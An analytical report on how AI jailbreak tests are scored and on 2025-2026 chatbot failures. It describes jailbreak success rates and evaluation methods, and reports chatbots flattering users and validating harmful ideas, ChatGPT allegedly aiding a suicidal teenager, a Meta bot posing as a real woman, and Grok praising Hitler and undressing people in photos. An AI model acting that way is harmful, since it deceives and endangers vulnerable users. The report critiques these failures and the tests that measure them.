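Safety tests, like tests of political bias, can give very different results depending on how the tester asks the questions. On 31 January 2025, the technology company Cisco published a test of R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported an attack success rate of 100%. Fortune (2025) wrote that R1 had "failed every single test". The model was already in the headlines because it rivalled OpenAI's best models and had reportedly cost only about $6 million to train.

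Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania randomly picked 50 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set that covers cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities and other harms. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people verified the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

Cisco defined the attack success rate as the percentage of requests for which the program found a jailbreak. R1 gave what Cisco called an "affirmative answer" to all 50 requests under attack, but it might still refuse some harmful requests typed in without a jailbreak. Fortune obscured this difference by describing the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts.

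Cisco ran every model at temperature 0. Temperature controls randomness, and at 0 a model always picks its most likely next word. This makes results easier to repeat but doesn't necessarily make the model more cautious, although ITPro took it to mean that the models were following their safeguards as strictly as possible.

Cisco ran the same test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Llama answered 96% of the harmful requests and o1-preview answered 26%, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. The other three models each answered at least 36%, SecurityWeek reported.

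R1 and Llama were only two requests apart. If they were equally easy to jailbreak and the program failed on two requests between them, both failures would be on Llama about a quarter of the time. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between the 50 requests R1 answered and the 13 o1-preview answered.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety, but its results offer little support for this. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The reasoning model o1-preview did best, and Llama, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training. Cisco sells AI security products, and its post recommended that businesses buy third-party safeguards.

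Still, other testers also found R1 unusually weak at refusing harmful requests. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used a different set of prompts, R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an updated R1 with a common jailbreak. The model answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

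### What DeepSeek published

Microsoft and Google could restrict their chatbots for every user within days. DeepSeek could do this only on its own service, because it had released R1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

DeepSeek later added a safety report to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek expanded the paper's safety information in response to peer reviewers, so the headlines may have had little influence.

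The safety report describes a filter on DeepSeek's own service that compares each user message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, V3, which checks the answer against eleven written standards. The service can then withdraw the answer.

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 and tested both versions again. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

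| | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone, plain questions | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with filter, plain questions | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| R1 alone, with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter, with jailbreaks | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The filter provided almost all of R1's protection under attack. With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than o1 (12.1%) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.2%). But DeepSeek wrote both the filter's keyword list and the test questions, so the filter may have worked better on this test than it would on requests written by other people.

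On plain questions, the filter reduced unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but increased refusals by 21.7. The other five points of refusals must have replaced answers that GPT-4o had judged safe, such as those that explained a risk and warned the user about it. DeepSeek considers such answers better than refusals.

DeepSeek advised other companies running R1 to add a similar filter but couldn't force them to. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with downloadable weights, CAISI pointed out that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if the model does well in tests.

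DeepSeek has been less open about its other safety work. According to Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, the company internally evaluated risks to public safety and kept the results private. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for its V4 models, published in April, gives no safety test results.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) soon tested V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test* and found that it refused every harmful request they made directly. But three fairly simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The researchers used DeepSeek's own API, so any filter the company ran there did not stop the attacks.

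### What moves the percentage

An attack success rate is the percentage of tested requests on which the attack succeeded. The tester chooses which requests to use, how many attempts to allow, who judges the answers and which parts of the system to include, and each choice can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench by putting the requests to it directly. The model alone scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety. Hiding its written reasoning raised the score to 58.0, using the filter instead raised it to 89.3, and doing both raised it to 96.3. A critic could therefore report that R1 fails 65% of the time, and DeepSeek that it fails less than 4% of the time, using the same model and requests.

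The choice of requests also affects the result, because a simple percentage counts a request for song lyrics as much as one for instructions for a weapon. DeepSeek attributed R1's low HarmBench score partly to its failure to refuse copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". It didn't give a score without those questions, so it is hard to know how much they lowered the result.

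The number of attempts can matter more than the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the 160 "harmful" prompts they had reviewed, which came from a published comparison of jailbreaks. That comparison had reported that a small Llama 2 model complied with 31% of the prompts when it got one try at each. Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak, but they turned up the model's randomness and took 50 answers to each prompt. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the published comparison had scored 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but repetition alone achieved most of the jailbreak's success rate. Cisco did not state how many attempts its program could make on each of the 50 requests.

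Comparisons between companies also depend on whether the tester includes the product's filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models instead of using the developers' services. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so CAISI presumably reached those through their developers. Some of the gap between 94% and 8% could therefore reflect filters that the downloaded R1 lacked. But CAISI also tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and TechRepublic reported that the American models complied 5% to 12% of the time. If that range includes gpt-oss, filters can't explain most of the gap.

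### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only under two conditions. One, which they call "conceptual coherence", is that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. A doctor wouldn't judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Comparing one jailbreak method's best of 392 answers (a rate of 89%) with another's single answer (31%) fails this condition.

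The other condition is "measurement validity", which means that each rate must measure what it is supposed to. The requests must be ones a safe model should refuse, and the judge must recognise harmful answers. Using the same judge for every model isn't enough, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests and give 20 harmful answers. An automated judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from both. Model A refuses in one short sentence, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its harmless answers as compliance. Model B explains at length why the request is dangerous, and the judge wrongly flags 25% of its harmless answers.

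| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful answers the judge flags | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless answers the judge flags | 4 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Reported attack success rate | 22% | 38% |

Model B looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe. In general, if a is the true rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is on average

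ta + f(1 − a)

A researcher who knows t and f for each model can calculate a as (reported rate − f) / (t − f). For Model B this gives (0.38 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25), or 20%. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak researchers rarely report their judge's errors separately for each model.

These errors occur in practice. Another group found that its judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't always reveal the problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two models with a true rate of 50%, but reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

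A model can also get a low rate because it isn't capable enough to give harmful answers. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's model for images and text seemed very safe, but concluded that this did not come from robust safety training. A model that doesn't understand a disguised request can't give a harmful answer to it, but a more capable version might.

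### Whether the answers were any use

Cisco counted an affirmative answer as a success, but such an answer can still be vague or wrong. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of this problem. In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a test that scores answers for how specific and convincing they are. They found that many published jailbreaks got the model to comply but made its answers worse. Other researchers found that many jailbroken answers were made up.

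In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". They used questions with known answers to measure how much accuracy a model lost under attack. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the jailbreak. Some of the largest losses came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the request, including one that Cisco's researchers had helped develop. Cisco presented its 2025 program as an advance on that attack. Some of R1's 50 answers might therefore not have helped a criminal, though Nikolić and colleagues did not test R1.

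Newer models give less reason for such doubts. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model they tested, lost only 7.7% when it could reason for as long as possible. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. That jailbreak also got past Anthropic's safety classifier at least 92% of the time on a separate set of 25 harmful biology prompts. Struppek and colleagues likewise found that V4-Pro stayed almost as capable as usual when jailbroken.

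Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Most of their jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. In a preliminary test on a longer, agentic task, the average loss in performance was 40%. They still conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a capable model less useful, and their results support this.

### Cisco's test of 15 models

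Cisco published a much larger test in May 2026. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 models without public weights from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also carried out 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversations |
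|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

News coverage gave the range as 8% to 88%. The Next Web reported the 88% under the headline *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons, but the 88% covers attacks of every kind.

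Cisco chose the prompts partly because they were hard for models to resist, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users would see a failure. The prompts also vary greatly in seriousness. Among single prompts, the categories that succeeded most often were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, such as legal or medical questions. Two models with the same rate could therefore differ much in how dangerous their failures were.

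Conley and Chang calculated the success rate per attack rather than per conversation, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If each attack on Nova 2 Lite had an independent 7.89% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about a third of the conversations. Cisco could then have reported 33% for the safest model it tested in conversation, without changing the test.

Conley and Chang conclude that a model's score on single prompts is a poor guide to how it copes with a persistent attacker. GPT-5.4's rate increased ninefold in conversations, but Amazon's three Nova models had much lower rates in conversations than on single prompts. Giving an attacker more chances is unlikely to make the attacker less successful. A likelier explanation is that the two tests used different requests and methods, in which case the difference between the rates does not isolate the effect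 of persistence.

Conley and Chang warn that the rates are not a true measure of harm. They did not recheck the judgments of success or publish the judge's error rates for each model. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, and did not measure whether the answers were useful.

The rates can't show whether models have become safer since 2025, either. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 26% in Cisco's first test, and GPT-5.4 scored 24.68% in conversations in the second. These scores aren't comparable, because Cisco had changed the requests, the attacks and its counting method.

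The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast is much more informative. Conley and Chang ran the same test on both and changed only whether the model reasoned before answering. Turning reasoning on cut the rate in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%. The judge may have erred more often on one version, but only a large difference in error rates could produce a gap of 45 points. Businesses that turn reasoning off to get faster answers may not know that this also makes the model easier to jailbreak. Conley and Chang want developers to publish the effects of such settings.

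## ChatGPT, Meta AI and harm to vulnerable users in 2025

In the most serious cases of 2025, people were using chatbots in ordinary ways, for advice or company, rather than trying to make them misbehave as Cisco's testers had. The chatbots went along with these users when they should have disagreed. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even if it is false or harmful. Flattering replies, like Sydney's declarations of love, tend to get past filters, and the people who receive them have little reason to complain.

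### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg for the example, a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

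OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes answers, the developer scores them on several measures, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score partly rewarded agreement.

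Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90% of the total and approval for 10%, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If quality counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial similarly combined to weaken the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

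OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, even though the company's written rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version. But the trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, and giving approval too much weight had probably caused the sycophancy.

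Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. OpenAI's review is unusually good evidence about how the failure happened, because the company has the training records and admitted a mistake. OpenAI didn't say how many people had received harmful replies, or whether any of them were harmed.

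### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update that made ChatGPT more flattering. Withdrawing that update therefore did not fix the behaviour his parents later complained about, and may have restored the version he had used.

His parents found the conversations on his devices after his death. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. In the complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually came to treat it as his closest confidant. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning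 sign, and offered to help him write a note.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the company never stopped a conversation. The software put the probability of self-harm above 50% for 181 of those messages and above 90% for 23. It gave the last photograph he sent a probability of zero, although his earlier messages made it clearly alarming. If these figures are right, the classifier, like Bing Chat's filter, missed a danger that was evident from the conversation as a whole.

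OpenAI answered in court on 25 November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. It said a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. OpenAI also said he had got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as creating a character.

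Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and undermine that advice in the next. A count of referrals wouldn't show this. The quotations in the complaint are strong evidence that ChatGPT produced dangerous replies, though the family's lawyers chose them from thousands of messages. Even a complete transcript can't establish whether Adam would have lived without those replies, because many things affect whether a person in crisis survives.

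The family amended the complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had weakened a rule requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm. Ending such a conversation can leave a frightened person alone. But continuing it is safer only if the model keeps responding well, and Adam's conversations went on for months.

The case remains unresolved. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined it with a dozen similar suits for pretrial proceedings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By a July hearing there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The families were still litigating in the San Francisco court in December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

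State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

### What OpenAI changed

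OpenAI had begun to respond before the Raines sued. In early August 2025 it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. On the day of the lawsuit it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), conceding that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

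A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. The controls, released on 29 September, let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls help only families who set them up, and the Raines hadn't known there was a risk.

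In September 2025 OpenAI announced software that would estimate from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they were under 18. ChatGPT would refuse to flirt with teenagers or to discuss suicide with them, even in fiction, and would apply the same rules when the software was unsure of someone's age. Adults whom the software mistook for teenagers could prove their age. OpenAI began releasing the software widely in January 2026.

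In 2026 OpenAI also worked on the problem of long conversations. It prepared a feature that lets users choose someone to be notified if they may need support, and began testing its models on simulated extended conversations about mental health. A later update gave the model short summaries of earlier worrying signs. OpenAI reported that this improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an error about a user's state of mind could affect later replies.

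### Meta's written rules

Adam Raine's parents had to use ChatGPT's replies to argue what decisions lay behind them, but in Meta's case a journalist obtained the company's written rules. On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, though it prohibited some explicitly sexual descriptions of children under 13.

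Meta confirmed the document was genuine. The company said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. It didn't publish the revised rules.

Four months earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors. Meta called those tests so manufactured as to be hypothetical, but made some changes. That objection has some force when a journalist has spent months coaxing a chatbot. It doesn't apply to the rules in the document, because an approved example of acceptable behaviour shows that the company had considered the behaviour and allowed it. The document could not show how often chatbots spoke to children in this way.

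Reuters also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment. A Meta chatbot with a female persona had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and later died of his injuries. Meta's rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people, so a model that followed every rule could have done the same.

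Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also restricted which chatbot characters teenagers could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents block the characters, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to all of the characters while it built a new version.

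| Published failure | Change | Time from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 25 April 2025 | New system prompt | 2 days |
| | Return to the previous version | 3 to 4 days |
| Reuters on Meta's rules, 14 August 2025 | Passages on children removed | Before publication |
| | New training for conversations with teenagers | Announced after 15 days |
| | Suspension of characters for teenagers | Announced after 5 months |
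| Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls | 34 days |
| | Default model retrained for signs of distress | 38 days |
| | Wide release of age estimation | 5 months |

Developers made their fastest changes in response to GPT-4o's flattery, which was mostly embarrassing, as one would expect if reputation drives them, but those changes were also the easiest. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, and Meta could delete a paragraph in minutes, whereas age-estimation software takes months to build. The longer delay came before the failures were published. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April, and more than four months passed between Adam Raine's death and the lawsuit.

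### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach to refusal in the same month, though not because of the lawsuit. With GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, it introduced a form of safety training called safe completions. Earlier models had learned to judge a request and then either answer fully or refuse. This works for obviously malicious requests but works badly when the same question could come from a student or a criminal, because a model that guesses wrong either withholds harmless information or gives dangerous detail.

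Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intention. One score measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy and another how helpful it is, and the training multiplies them:

reward = safety × helpfulness

A detailed but dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 receives no reward, however helpful it is. An answer that explains the general principle but leaves out the dangerous details might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so the model learns to prefer a partial answer, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

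OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier reasoning model it had trained to refuse, especially on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. It also reported that GPT-5's unsafe answers were less severe. OpenAI ran these comparisons itself and wrote the policy that defined a safe answer.

In principle, the method suits cases where a user hides a dangerous purpose behind a story, as OpenAI says Adam did, because the information is equally dangerous whatever the excuse. It is less obviously suited to sycophancy, because a warm reply that encourages a delusion may contain no dangerous information, and a judge has to recognise the delusion to mark the reply down. OpenAI's later tests suggest that safe completions did not solve this problem.

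### How many people are in crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. It had retrained its default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and it compared the 3 October version with the 15 August version.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Desired answers in tests, August | Desired answers in tests, October |
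|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000, though the groups may overlap. The August model was already a version of GPT-5 with safe-completion training, and it did worst on delusions and attachment, where the usual mistake is to agree too much.

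The 27% was an automated score on conversations that OpenAI had picked because they were difficult. In *ChatGPT*, the technology site heise online mistook it for a measure of real conversations, which would mean that ChatGPT had mishandled nearly three-quarters of those with signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder reported that external experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problems with the new model than with GPT-4o. The clinicians did not always agree about which answers were acceptable.

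OpenAI said that inadequate answers in real conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it didn't say how common they had been. If 10% of answers had been inadequate, 2% to 3.5% would still be. Among 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, that would affect 24,000 to 42,000 a week, assuming one conversation each. If 1% had been inadequate, it would affect 2,400 to 4,200.

Only the developer can supply these denominators, because only it has the conversations. Journalists and lawyers see the conversations that someone chooses to disclose. Researchers can pose as users, as they later did when they played teenagers planning violence, but this measures how a chatbot answers a given message, not how many real people send one. It would also be unacceptable for OpenAI to simply publish its users' most private conversations.

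Outsiders therefore can't check how OpenAI recognised a crisis, which matters a great deal because such crises are so rare. Suppose 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and the detection software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 0.23% of users, and more than 40% of those would be false alarms. If it missed half the real cases and raised no false alarms, it would flag only 0.075%. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change the figures considerably.

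An independent auditor with confidential access to a sample of conversations could check the estimate's definitions and errors. Repeating the estimate would also help. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety research at OpenAI, argued in the *New York Times* that the company should publish such figures regularly, since a single estimate doesn't show whether things are getting better. Neither an audit nor regular publication would show what happened to people after they closed the chat.

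### Treating adults like adults

Many users wanted looser limits, even as parents and prosecutors demanded tighter ones. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model's warmth that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some had come to depend on it emotionally, which was part of the danger but also made its removal painful. In September, users complained that ChatGPT was switching them to a more cautious model without their permission whenever a conversation turned emotional.

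On 14 October Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company had now mitigated the serious risks and could relax the rules in most cases. It would allow more from December, including erotica for adults who had verified their age, under the principle "treat adult users like adults". After criticism, he added that OpenAI would not loosen its policies on mental health and would continue to treat people in crisis differently.

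Altman's argument is reasonable up to a point. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, a rule that makes ChatGPT guarded with everyone also makes it slightly worse for the other 99.85%. But when he declared the serious risks mitigated, the retrained model was eleven days old and OpenAI had not yet published its test results. The argument also depends on identifying the users at risk, and age checks would not identify adults in crisis.

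Users continued to complain about ChatGPT's tone, objecting that it told them to breathe or calm down when they had asked an ordinary question. This is a form of over-refusal in which the model answers but treats the person as fragile. OpenAI promised that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, would make fewer unnecessary refusals and moralise less.

OpenAI moved the adult features from December 2025 to early 2026, then postponed them again. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that the age-estimation software had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that the company's wellbeing advisers had objected to the plan. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the erotic chatbot indefinitely.

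## Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images

While OpenAI kept postponing its adult features, Elon Musk's company xAI had already released some. It added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to its chatbot Grok in August 2025, according to TechSpot (2026). Bad publicity might have less effect on a company that sells its chatbot as less restricted, because some of its customers want one that shocks people. Grok also replies publicly to users on X, the social network xAI owns, so journalists and researchers can see many of its failures without testing it themselves.

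### The "MechaHitler" posts

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed the system prompt it publishes for Grok. The new version included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July, Grok's account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the bot offline that day and deleted many of the posts.

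xAI apologised late on Friday night, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, but it blamed a different change. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had accidentally brought back some old instructions, according to the statement that The Post Millennial (2025) printed. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said the update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. It was active for 16 hours, or until about 3 pm the next day, and was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company.

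The timing supports xAI's account, since the published instruction dated from the weekend and the problem peaked on the Tuesday. But both sets of instructions encouraged the same kind of behaviour, so their combined effect may have caused the problem. Only xAI could check this, because outsiders could read the published prompt but not the old instructions.

The claim that the model was not at fault is less convincing. A model can be blunt without praising Hitler, and one with strong safety training should refuse to praise him whatever tone its instructions ask for. Giving the same instructions to rival models would have helped show how much of the fault lay in Grok's training.

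A week after the posts, xAI reported two problems with its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral story about MechaHitler and sometimes gave that name. When they asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompts again and published the changes (Willison, 2025). Live web search allowed a published failure to affect a later model within days, whereas Sydney had resurfaced in Llama more than a year after the Bing transcripts.

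### Pictures of real people

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit any image on the network with Grok in one click. Many used it to remove the clothes of someone in a photograph or put them in a bikini. They replied to the photograph with their request, and Grok posted the result publicly underneath.

Users did not need a jailbreak to get sexualised images from Grok. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026), of the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Almost all were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Some teenagers had asked for a harmless edit of their own picture, and other users then asked for sexual ones. Grok complied in every such case that Bouchaud describes.

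Interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Kind of event | What happened |
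|---|---|---|
| By 3 January | Publicity | News agencies report on the images |
| 5 January | Official action | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X |
| By 6 January | Official action | Governments in several countries object |
| 8–9 January | Restriction | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Official action | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia does |
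| 12 January | Official action | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | Official action | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 14 January | Restriction | X says Grok's account will no longer show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users |
| 22 January | Publicity | Researchers and the *New York Times* publish counts of the images |
| 26 January | Official action | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

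*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an early post from Grok's account that read like a company statement: "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The account publishes text the model generates, so the post was weak evidence that xAI was fixing the safeguards.

The first restriction followed several days of press coverage, Ofcom's letter and the objections described in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026), so the timing doesn't show whether the press coverage prompted it. The restriction sharply reduced the number of images but let paying users continue undressing people in images (Futurism, 2026). Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called this "an insult" and reminded xAI that the law allowed Britain to block its services, according to *Ofcom launches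 investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (nen.press).

Only the second restriction made Grok refuse the requests themselves, and it came after two countries had blocked the chatbot and Ofcom had opened a formal case. Official action may have achieved what publicity could not, but the timing does not prove this. Press coverage was also growing that week, and xAI's engineers may have started work on the stronger restriction before any government acted.

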